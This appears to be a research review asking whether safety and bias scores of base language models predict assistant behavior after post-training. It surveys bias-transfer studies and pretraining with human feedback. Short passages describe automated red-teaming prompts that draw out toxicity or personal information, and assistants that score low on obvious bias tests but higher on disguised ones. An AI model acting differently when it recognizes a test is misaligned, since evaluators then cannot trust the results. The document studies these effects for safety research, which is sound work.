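# Do safety measurements of base models predict behavior after post-training?

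## What the question asks and how to measure prediction

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. It has no settled role, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question or the rest of a forum thread. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers requests and declines some of them.

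Researchers run safety tests both before and after post-training. On base models, they measure how often a continuation turns toxic, how strongly the model associates occupations with one sex, or which of two actions it picks for an imagined AI system. Developers mostly want these scores to predict how the finished assistant will behave. It is far from obvious that they do, since post-training is meant to change behavior.

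### From base model to assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually full record of one training sequence, with the data and test scores for two models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining uses as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. The models learn grammar and knowledge at this stage, along with any stereotypes and instructions for crime that got past the filters.

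Midtraining keeps the task of predicting the next token but changes the training data. For Olmo 3, it covers 100 billion tokens, with much more mathematics, code and question answering than in pretraining. According to *ReMiT* (2026), midtraining usually uses better data and lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to nearly zero. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, while *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also includes lengthening the text a model can take in at once.

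The boundary between base training and post-training is loose, which affects safety test results. Olmo 3's midtraining data include about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers and another 8 billion of worked reasoning. Midtraining on such data gives a base model many examples of assistant behavior, and its safety scores partly reflect them.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The SFT set for Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model has about 2.25 million examples, and roughly 86,000 of them (4%) come from safety datasets. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring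 answers more likely. Olmo 3's RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no set devoted to safety.

### Why anyone wants an early reading

The most obvious reason to measure safety in the base model is that a developer who learns only after post-training that the pretraining data were at fault has to repeat base training, the stage that uses the most compute. Base training took over 90% of Olmo 3's compute and about 47 of the 56 days spent on the first 32B reasoning model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted about 1.12 million processor hours for the 32B base (including a first round of SFT), a further 96,561 for the reasoning model and 7,128 for the plain chat model.

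Developers choose the training data even earlier. Before the main run, the Olmo team trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mix of sources. They then fitted a regression to predict test scores from the mix and picked the mix with the best predicted score. Developers could add a safety metric to this search with little extra compute, but models this small make poor assistants, so the metric would have to work on base models.

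A safety measurement taken during the main training run could also justify stopping the run. But even ability is hard to judge then, because the learning rate strongly affects a partly trained model's scores. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of four checkpoints to get a steadier estimate.

A developer who publishes a base model's weights faces a different problem, because other people then choose the post-training. Testing the developer's own assistant reveals little about the models those people produce, and the base model is the last version the developer can examine before they change it.

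Once a base model exists, turning it into a chat model costs under 1% of what the base cost, and turning it into a reasoning model costs about 9%, so developers could build the assistant and test it instead of relying on base metrics. The Olmo team did something close to this when it put its candidate midtraining mixes through a quick SFT and then the assistant tests. The cost of final runs understates the total, since Morrison and colleagues found that over 91% of the processor time in every post-training stage went to experiments and discarded runs. Even so, base metrics are useful mainly where a trial post-training is impossible or uninformative, as with tiny proxy models, half-finished runs and other people's pipelines.

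### Three claims about a base score

Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a score predicts an outcome measured later. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies terms from psychological testing to AI evaluation, treats it as a form of criterion validity, meaning agreement with an external criterion. The other form, concurrent validity, compares a test with a criterion measured at the same time. A toxicity score can describe a base model accurately without predicting anything about the assistant trained from it.

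Let *X* be the safety score of a base model, *P* a post-training pipeline (a fixed sequence of stages, with its data and settings), and *Y* the safety score of the assistant that *P* produces. The question is how well *X* predicts *Y*, given *P*. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly describes training as stages applied in turn to a random network, which is scored only at the end, so the best pretraining is the one that gives the best score after all the later stages.

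Discussions of this question often run three claims together.

One possible finding is that the effect of an intervention survives *P*. Suppose a developer trains two base models that differ only in whether a filter removed toxic pages, then puts both through *P*. If the resulting assistants differ by more than chance would explain, the filter's effect survived. This is a causal finding about the filter, and it doesn't require measuring *X*.

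Another claim is that *X* ranks different base models correctly, so that the model with the lower harm score becomes the less harmful assistant. This claim is about the metric, and it can be false even when interventions last, because *X* may not detect a filter's durable effect. *X* may also detect a difference between two models that *P* then removes.

The most demanding claim is that *X* predicts the level of *Y*, for example that a model will comply with 14% of harmful requests. Such a forecast must account for the post-training pipeline, because models trained from the same base model share one value of *X* but can differ widely in *Y*. Olmo 3's 32B reasoning and chat models share a base model. On the team's safety score, where higher is safer, the reasoning model scored 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after RL. A longer run of the same RL, still without a safety set, raised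 its score to 83.6. The chat model scored 92.1, 88.9 and 89.5 at its three stages.

The 7B models scored 70.7 after the reasoning pipeline and 87.6 after the chat pipeline. That put them two points ahead of the first 32B release in reasoning and two points behind it in chat. Switching pipelines moved the score much more, by 17 to 21 points. However, the two bases share most of their training data, so comparing them is a poor test of how much a base can matter.

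Different decisions require different kinds of prediction. To choose a data mix, a developer only needs base model scores to rank the resulting assistants correctly. To stop a run because its assistant would be too dangerous, the developer needs to predict how dangerous the assistant would be. Releasing open weights based on a base model's score requires that the score predict behavior even after post-training pipelines the developer has never seen.

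### A worked example with three models

Three hypothetical base models, A, B and C, comply with 60, 40 and 20 of 100 harmful requests. The percentage of requests a model complies with is its attack success rate, and lower is safer. The developer then puts all three models through the same post-training pipeline and repeats the test.

Two numbers describe what happened. Gap retention compares a pair of models before and after:

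gap retention = (*Y*<sub>A</sub> − *Y*<sub>C</sub>) / (*X*<sub>A</sub> − *X*<sub>C</sub>)

Kendall's tau measures rank agreement, which depends only on the order of the models. Tau is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (order reversed), and tied pairs count as zero.

| Outcome | Before (A, B, C) | After (A, B, C) | Gap retention, A and C | Rank agreement |
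|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 60, 40, 20 | 45, 25, 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Shrinks | 60, 40, 20 | 20, 14, 8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Vanishes | 60, 40, 20 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses | 60, 40, 20 | 8, 14, 20 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Appears only later | 40, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 10; then 30, 20, 10 after more fine-tuning | undefined | 0 |

Scores can remain predictable even when the gap between models shrinks. Here the models keep their order and their scores fall on the line *Y* = 0.3*X* + 2, so a fourth base model that scored 50 should end at 17. In the reversed case, the scores fall on the line *Y* = 26 − 0.3*X*. A developer who knew that this pipeline reverses the order could forecast just as exactly, but one who assumed that a lower *X* means a safer assistant would choose C, the worst of the three. Prediction fails when the relation between *X* and *Y* changes from pipeline to pipeline and the developer can't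 tell in advance how it will change.

In the last row, the three base models look alike, and so do the three assistants. Differences appear only after a customer fine-tunes each assistant on harmless arithmetic problems. Gap retention can't be calculated here because it would require dividing by the gap between the base models, which is zero. A study that stopped at the assistants would have found no difference. To avoid missing such differences, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests at three points: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the same model after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

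Gap retention depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio. In the shrinking case, the gap falls by 70% in points, but the ratio of A's compliance rate to C's falls only from 3 to 2.5. In the persisting case, that ratio rises from 3 to 9. The ratio may be more useful for a service that handles millions of conversations. Gap retention is also erratic when the base gap is small, since a two-point gap that grows to three by chance counts as 150% retained. Rank agreement ignores the size of gaps, and a metric with no predictive value would still rank three models correctly one time in six by chance, so validation needs many more than three models.

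### How a comparison misleads

Even a careful calculation can give a misleading result if *X* and *Y* measure different things. Sam and colleagues test their base models with the opening of a harmful text and record whether the model continues it. They test the later models on four benchmarks of harmful requests. Each test suits its stage, since base models don't reliably answer requests. But if the two rankings disagree, post-training may have reordered the models, or the two tests may rank models differently even without post-training.

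*X* and *Y* could correlate weakly because the tests behind them measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often produce only weakly correlated rankings of models. A weak correlation between *X* and *Y* is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that post-training erased anything. Running at least one identical test before and after post-training helps separate the two explanations.

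Scores can also cluster at the bottom of the scale, which statisticians call a floor effect. Many assistants refuse nearly everything on a familiar test, as in the row where all three models comply with a single request out of 100, so the test can't distinguish between them. A model that would comply with 3% of such requests in the long run still has about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing all 100. A floor effect can make a gap between models seem to have disappeared when harder requests would still reveal it.

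Ability tests have the same problem with weak models. Small models score no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so Ettinger and colleagues instead used a continuous measure for them, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. This measure changes even when the number of correct answers does not. A safety test could likewise track the probability of a harmful answer instead of counting completed harmful answers.

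Prompt format can distort test scores. Chat models rely on special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When the Olmo team put these tokens into trial midtraining data, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. It was 46.02 when the same chat layout was written in ordinary characters. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it was emitting the special tokens in its answers, and the scoring program could no longer read most of those answers. The same fault could make a model look harmless on a safety test, because a scorer that finds no readable harmful answer may well record the response as safe.

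In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested models by asking them to choose between two actions. They added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so that the base models would be familiar with this kind of question, repeated that material in chat format during SFT, and averaged every score over eight variations of the prompt. These steps make scores from before and after post-training easier to compare, but they also mean that these base models have practiced the test format, which other base models may not have done.

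## Bias metrics of pretrained models and bias after fine-tuning

Research on social bias contains the earliest and largest group of studies that score a model before and after further training. Most of this research predates chat assistants. Until about 2022, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained language model for a single task, such as sorting comments into toxic and harmless ones. Researchers worried that stereotypes from pretraining would make the resulting classifier treat groups of people differently. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda et al., 2022) calls this idea the bias transfer hypothesis. If it is true, a pretrained model's bias score should at least roughly predict how the fine-tuned model behaves.

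### How researchers measure bias at each stage

Intrinsic metrics measure bias in a pretrained model's representations or probabilities, and extrinsic metrics measure bias in behavior on a task. In this line of work, the intrinsic score is *X* and the extrinsic score is *Y*.

The most common intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. A word embedding represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Cosine similarity, written cos, measures how alike two vectors are and has a maximum of 1. WEAT needs two sets of target words, such as stereotypically male occupations (*T*<sub>1</sub>) and stereotypically female ones (*T*<sub>2</sub>). It also needs two sets of attribute words, such as male words (*A*<sub>1</sub>) and female words (*A*<sub>2</sub>).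 Each target word *t* gets an association score, and WEAT compares the averages of the two target sets:

*s*(*t*) = mean of cos(*t*, *a*) over *A*<sub>1</sub> − mean of cos(*t*, *a*) over *A*<sub>2</sub>

WEAT effect size = (mean of *s* over *T*<sub>1</sub> − mean of *s* over *T*<sub>2</sub>) / standard deviation of *s* over all target words

If "physician" has an average similarity of 0.40 to the male words and 0.30 to the female words, its *s* is 0.10. An effect size of zero means both sets of occupations have the same average *s*. Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT to show that embeddings reproduce the results of a psychological test of people's implicit associations. Other researchers later used it to judge whether a model was safe to build on. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers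 since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence-level version.

WEAT assumes one fixed vector per word. Masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so they need a different metric. These models learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, and they do not write continuations as today's base models do. The CrowS-Pairs score uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". It hides each shared word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

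CPS(*S*) = sum of log *P*(*w* | the rest of *S*), over the words *w* that both sentences share

The model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher CPS, minus 50. A score of zero means no overall preference, and 50 means the stereotypical sentence gets the higher CPS in every pair. The CPS formula scores the words the two sentences share because otherwise a common name such as John would raise a sentence's score.

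Extrinsic metrics usually compare error rates between groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal recall, which is the share of true cases that the system finds. Predictive parity requires equal precision, which is the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct. Suppose a hiring program accepts 80 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women, along with 20 unqualified men and 15 unqualified women. Recall is 80% for men and 60% for women, but precision is 80% for both. The program fails equality of opportunity but satisfies predictive parity, so the bias that a study tries to predict depends on which errors the researcher counts.

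### Word embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT rises and falls with these gaps. They trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made more biased and less biased versions of each. To change the bias, they either removed stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or moved chosen word vectors closer together or farther apart after training. They then froze each version and used it as input to a system they trained for either hate speech detection or coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

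Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT and the performance gaps held in all conditions. In English coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both the precision gap and the recall gap for word2vec, but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose with WEAT among models whose word vectors had been moved and fell with WEAT among those whose training text had been edited. Pooling the data obscured both trends. Spanish hate speech detection showed almost no positive correlations, and the one exception was probably noise.

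The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the direction of the bias. The English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women with unmodified fastText embeddings, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two metrics in many of these comparisons had measured different stereotypes. One WEAT word list, for example, tests whether embeddings associate men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference test WinoBias covers stereotypes about occupations. In one WinoBias sentence, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients, and the system must decide whom the pronoun refers to. Katô and Miyao computed WEAT on the occupations and pronouns from WinoBias for 45 embeddings with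 different degrees of bias.

With matched word lists, the rank correlation between WEAT and the WinoBias gaps was 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the algorithm and the type of gap, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the older lists. Matching the words did not help in hate speech detection, where the correlations for gender and race ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference on WinoBias depends on almost the same association between an occupation and a pronoun that WEAT measures. Hate speech detection depends on much more than whether a tweet contains a hateful word.

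Katô and Miyao built the more and less biased embeddings from expanded versions of the matched word lists, so their intervention moved the words on which both metrics rely. The high correlations therefore show that turning one bias up or down in an embedding changes both scores together. Forecasting is harder for a developer choosing among independently trained embeddings, because those differ in many other ways. A WEAT score of zero also does not mean a system is fair, since at that score the coreference systems still did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 in F1 (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1).

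Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, isolated the effect of the test sentences using RoBERTa models fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from online biographies. Their intrinsic metric was how easily gender could be extracted from a model's internal representations. When they measured it on the biographies, it accounted for 57% of the variation between models in one extrinsic metric (*r*² = 0.567). The *r*² fell to 0.025 when they measured the intrinsic metric on WinoBias sentences instead and kept the same extrinsic metric on the biographies.

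The representations came from models that had already been fine-tuned, so even the higher figure does not show that bias can be predicted from the base model. The extrinsic metric was no more stable. For each profession, Orgad and Belinkov compared the precision gap between men and women with the share of women in the training data. The correlation reversed from 0.71 on the original test set to −0.89 after they removed biographies until each profession had equal numbers of men and women.

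### Masked language models

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, came closest to asking whether intrinsic scores rank models correctly. They applied three debiasing methods to each of seven masked language models, which gave 28 models including the originals. They scored all 28 on three intrinsic metrics, then fine-tuned them on three tasks and measured gender bias on each: predicting occupations from biographies, rating the similarity of two sentences, and judging whether one sentence implies another.

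The table gives the rank agreement as Kendall's tau. In each cell, the left number uses the intrinsic score from before fine-tuning, and the right number uses the score from after. The StereoSet score is based on the words that differ between paired sentences. AULA shows the model the whole sentence and weights each word by the attention it receives.

| Bias measured in | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AULA |
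|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation prediction | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Sentence implication | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Only two of the nine correlations, 0.53 and 0.30, differed from zero by more than chance would explain. The nine average 0.11. With 28 models, a true correlation of 0.2 would be hard to tell from zero, so a weak relation remains possible. Still, the results rule out using CrowS-Pairs to pick the model that will be fairest in occupation prediction. Some of the disagreement may arise because CrowS-Pairs covers race, religion and age as well as gender, while all three tasks tested only gender, a mismatch that Katô and Miyao later identified.

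Debiasing lowered the intrinsic scores, but in two of the three tasks it tended to raise the bias after fine-tuning. One method, applied to a version of BERT, improved all three intrinsic scores and worsened all three task scores. To see how this happened, Kaneko and colleagues tested two models and their debiased versions every 500 steps during 5,500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias in the task rose during fine-tuning in both the original and debiased models.

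The fine-tuning data could teach bias through its text or its labels. The data for sentence implication contained 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones. Labels could also carry a stereotype, for example by marking "A nurse is walking" as implying that a woman is walking. Debiasing held up best in the sentence-similarity task, which had 5,700 examples, compared with 251,000 and 392,700 for the other two tasks. Kaneko and colleagues think that shorter fine-tuning altered the debiased models less.

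### How much comes from the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of pretraining from that of the fine-tuning data. They used RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, on two tasks. One was to predict a person's occupation, from 28 options, using an online biography with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, where classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims. Including all the modified versions, they fine-tuned about 60 variants.

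For occupations, the upstream score was how strongly the pretrained model preferred "she" to "he" in sentences such as "[pronoun] is a nurse", corrected for each pronoun's baseline probability. The downstream score was the ratio of recall for women's biographies to recall for men's. For toxicity, the upstream score was the negative sentiment of the words the model used to describe each of 50 identity terms, and the downstream score was how often the classifier wrongly flagged comments containing that term.

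In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Occupations with a stronger gender association before fine-tuning tended to have a larger recall gap afterward. Because these correlations compare items within one model, they don't show whether a more biased base model becomes a more biased classifier, which a developer choosing between base models needs to know.

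Steed and colleagues tested that question more directly by intervening on the model. They added random noise to its word embeddings, applied a debiasing algorithm at different strengths, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. These interventions changed upstream bias drastically but barely changed downstream bias in the occupation task. A classifier with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining lowered the median bias somewhat, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

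A regression then compared the two sources of bias. For occupations it had this form:

log(recall ratio) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × upstream bias + *β*<sub>2</sub> × share of women's biographies in the fine-tuning data + adjustments for sentence template and model

If bias transferred from pretraining, *β*<sub>1</sub>, the coefficient on upstream bias, should be positive and larger than *β*<sub>2</sub>, the coefficient on the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women. Across all the pretrained variants, *β*<sub>1</sub> was −0.018 and *β*<sub>2</sub> was 0.633. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of women's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the recall ratio. In the unmodified model, upstream bias and the choice of template explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias. Adding the share of women's biographies raised this to 50% and turned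 the upstream coefficient from slightly positive to slightly negative. Most of the original correlation of 0.43 therefore arose because the web text used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning contain the same gender patterns.

Upstream bias kept more of its predictive value in the toxicity task. After Steed and colleagues controlled for the fine-tuning data, an increase of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negative sentiment toward a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of a group's mentions in the fine-tuning data that were toxic was associated with 6.3% more. The fine-tuning data again mattered more, but ignoring the pretrained model would have made a forecast less accurate.

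Cleaning the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias from pretrained models, which suggests that those data were not its only source. Balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies left the pattern of bias almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94 between the patterns before and after balancing. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term removed the original pattern only in models without pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because it had learned from web text that people use the word as an insult.

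In the toxicity task, therefore, either the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data seems able to introduce bias when the other doesn't. This would explain why debiasing the pretrained model often has little effect, and it implies that the pretrained model matters most when the fine-tuning data contain nothing about the group.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments on the same two datasets with BERT (110 million parameters). The fine-tuning data again had the larger coefficient in both tasks, although their regression left out the adjustments for template and model. Rebalancing again failed, so they searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she" and deleted the 75 most relevant ones from the biographies. This reduced the bias for every occupation in the pretrained model. Words other than pronouns had been revealing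 gender, so the earlier rebalancing had left most of the signal in place. The title overstates the results, because deleting identity terms from the toxicity data still worked only when the model had no pretraining.

### Upstream changes that lasted

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) got a more hopeful result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* by debiasing at a different point. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on a task while penalizing bias, discarded the output layer, and then fine-tuned the rest of the model again with no penalty. One method penalized the model when its decision relied heavily on words such as "Muslim" or "black". Another penalized it when a second classifier could recover a sensitive attribute, such as dialect, from the model's representations.

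The simplest test used half of a set of posts from the social network Gab for each round of training. It measured how unevenly the hate speech detector raised false alarms about different groups on 77,000 template sentences. This disparity was 21.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 17.7 for two rounds without a penalty and 10.0 when the first round included one. Applying the penalty in the final round instead lowered it to 4.8. On the Gab posts, the penalty in the first round lowered the disparity only slightly, from 37.4 to 34.3. The benefit also carried over to new datasets and tasks, but less reliably when one model had to address several kinds of bias.

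Kaneko and colleagues objected that Jin and colleagues' evidence on gender stereotypes came from one model and two datasets. This is a fair objection for gender, but Jin and colleagues also tested bias against dialects and named groups, using six datasets in all. The two findings are compatible. Jin and colleagues changed how the model makes decisions in tasks much like the final one, whereas the methods that Kaneko and colleagues tested changed the model's general associations between words. An intervention may last longer if it resembles the later task. Jin and colleagues showed that an intervention's effect can survive fine-tuning, but they did not test whether any score of the pretrained model predicts bias after fine-tuning.

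Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that biases from pretraining could survive fine-tuning in image models too, even when the researchers had removed the bias from the fine-tuning dataset. This fits the toxicity results of Steed and colleagues, in which deleting identity terms from the fine-tuning data did not remove the associations a pretrained model had learned for them.

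### Generative models and their instruction-tuned versions

The older conclusion applies only partly to today's language models. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, preserves the pattern of bias much better than task fine-tuning did. Almost no studies have tested whether bias scores rank different base models correctly.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias after Prompting* that the earlier studies found little transfer because they examined masked models, adapted them by fine-tuning, and used different metrics before and after fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* uses the same metric at every stage. The metric measures, for each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, how much more often the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she". The overall score is the average size of these differences, and zero is ideal.

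Instruction tuning slightly reduced bias in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B and left its distribution across occupations nearly unchanged. Mistral's bias score fell from 40.9 to 34.1, and Falcon's fell from 30.9 to 29.5. Across occupations, the scores before and after tuning correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

These results probably differ from those for masked models for several reasons. The older studies gave the model a new output layer and trained it on labels that correlated with gender. Instruction tuning keeps the output layer, and its data contain few examples that would teach a new link between pronouns and occupations. Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same sentences before and after tuning, which removes the mismatch that lowered the correlations in the earlier work.

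But a correlation of 0.98 across occupations does not show that the metric can be used to choose between models. The gap between Mistral and Falcon shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6, a gap retention of 0.46, and their order stayed the same. This is only one pair of models, from two developers with different post-training pipelines.

In a larger comparison from the same study, Sivakumar and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, first without instructions and then with three worked examples in the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. Within each model, bias scores across occupations correlated at 0.94 or higher between the two settings. The ranking of the four models was less stable, with a Kendall's tau of 0.33. Llama 3 8B was the most biased without instructions but third most biased with the examples.

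The level of bias also varied with prompting. Llama 3 70B's bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 with a plain instruction to answer the question, while the correlation across its occupations was 0.94. For Llama 3 8B, adding sentences that asserted the opposite of common stereotypes, such as that all drummers are women, made the correlation negative (−0.62). With the same kind of sentences, Falcon's correlation was 0.87. An intrinsic score can therefore identify which occupations a model stereotypes but poorly estimate how much bias users will encounter.

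Two studies from 2026 found that instruction tuning reduces bias or shifts its level without erasing the pattern. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) tested Mistral, Llama and Qwen models on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions don't give enough information to answer, so any confident answer is a guess. Base models chose the stereotypical answer more often than their instruction-tuned versions did, but the tuned versions were still biased. For combinations of attributes, such as race and gender together, both versions had equally low scores. The study suggests that some base models may already have had safety training, in which case comparing base and tuned models would understate the effect of post-training.

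*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared the expertise scores that models produced for prompts naming a demographic group and an occupation. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores and mostly preserved the order of the groups, with exceptions such as a lower score for white people in Gemma 2 9B. The distribution of scores across occupations changed considerably. In this study, a base model would have predicted the ranking of groups better than the ranking of occupations, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues found the strongest agreement for occupations.

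All these results rely on tests that a tuned model may recognize as tests of bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) gave assistants tasks that test for stereotypes more or less openly. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini had low stereotype scores on the obvious tests and much higher scores on tasks that did not look like bias tests. Grok 4.1, which the study treats as less aligned, averaged above 0.82 across all tasks and rarely refused. These models come from different companies and have different base models, so the comparison can't establish that post-training caused the difference. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that alignment increases implicit racial bias by making models less aware of race. If this effect is common, a base model's score could predict the assistant's hidden bias better than its score on a standard benchmark, but none of these studies measured enough pairs of base models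 and assistants to test this.

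## Pretraining with human feedback

The bias studies mostly used pretrained models as they were or edited them after pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, changed the pretraining itself. They scored the training text for undesirable content and trained with those scores from the start, so that the model could learn from undesirable text without imitating it. The resulting base models behaved much better than models that got the same feedback only late in training. The study did not show that a base model's score predicts how an assistant will behave.

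All the models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Olmo 3's smaller model has 56 times as many parameters and saw roughly 1,800 times as many tokens. Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for three tasks:

- avoiding toxic text, where a classifier called Detoxify estimates the probability that a passage is toxic
- avoiding personal information, where a detector counts names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character
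- writing Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide, where a checker counts violations per character

The term "human feedback" applies only loosely here. Detoxify was trained on human ratings of online comments, but the Python checker only applies fixed rules, and the personal information detector combines rules with a trained model.

The team tested each model by having it write 4,096 short samples with no prompt, then averaging the scores given by the same program that labeled the training data. They called this average the misalignment score, and lower is better. Because the same program did both jobs, a low score could partly reflect text that suits the program's quirks.

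### Conditional training and its rivals

The method that worked best, conditional training, attaches a label to every piece of text and otherwise leaves pretraining alone. A program splits each document into segments (sentences, or lines of code) and scores them. It puts a "good" tag before each segment that passes a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest, leaving a random 1% of segments untagged. The model then learns to predict the tagged document token by token. For a document with segments *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> and tags *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>n</sub>, training maximizes

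*L*(*x*) = log *π*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub>, *x*<sub>n</sub>)

where *π* is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. This is the ordinary pretraining objective applied to text with tags in it. An insult still teaches the model vocabulary and grammar, but the model learns to expect insults after the "bad" tag. When it is time to generate text, the team starts the model with the "good" tag. In the toxicity and personal-information tasks they also set the probability of both tags to zero, so the model cannot change modes halfway through.

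The team compared conditional training with standard pretraining and four other ways to use the scores. Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and trains on the rest several times. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of acceptable segments and lowers that of each token in unacceptable ones. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's influence on training by exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the segment's score (here, higher is better) and *β* sets how much the score matters. Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the model's own estimate of the expected score from *R*.

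### Results for the base models

At the end of training, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. Scores for the conditional and filtered models kept falling throughout training and did not clearly level off. Filtering was usually second best, but it beat conditional training on Python style. The two regression methods barely improved on standard pretraining.

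In the online discussion of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a reply from the team explains that only about the safest 5% of sentences received the "good" tag, so a sentence could be free of abuse and still not receive it. The conditional model was therefore imitating unusually mild text, and its samples were somewhat less diverse than the standard model's. According to the same reply, the model tends to write toxic text after the "bad" tag. The same weights therefore have at least two toxicity scores, and 0.0011 is the score with the "good" tag. To predict the assistant's behavior from this score, a developer has to know which of these behaviors the post-training data will bring out, and ordinary chat data contain neither tag.

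Korbak and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Over ten rounds, they showed it the prompts that had worked best so far and asked it to write new ones likely to draw out bad text. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score over all the prompts was up to ten times lower than the standard model's. Both models got worse with each round.

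Results for the single most effective prompts were less consistent. On toxicity, the best prompt listed for the standard model produced replies with an average score of 0.96, against 0.16 for the conditional model. But the conditional model scored higher on personal information (0.058 against 0.036), where it readily continued a list of email addresses, and on Python (0.71 against 0.41). These are extreme cases from a search, so they are noisier than the averages. Still, unprompted samples were an imperfect guide to behavior under attack even in the same base model. Unlikelihood training provides stronger evidence of this, since it slightly improved the unprompted score for personal information but produced the least robust model on that task.

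### Early feedback against late feedback

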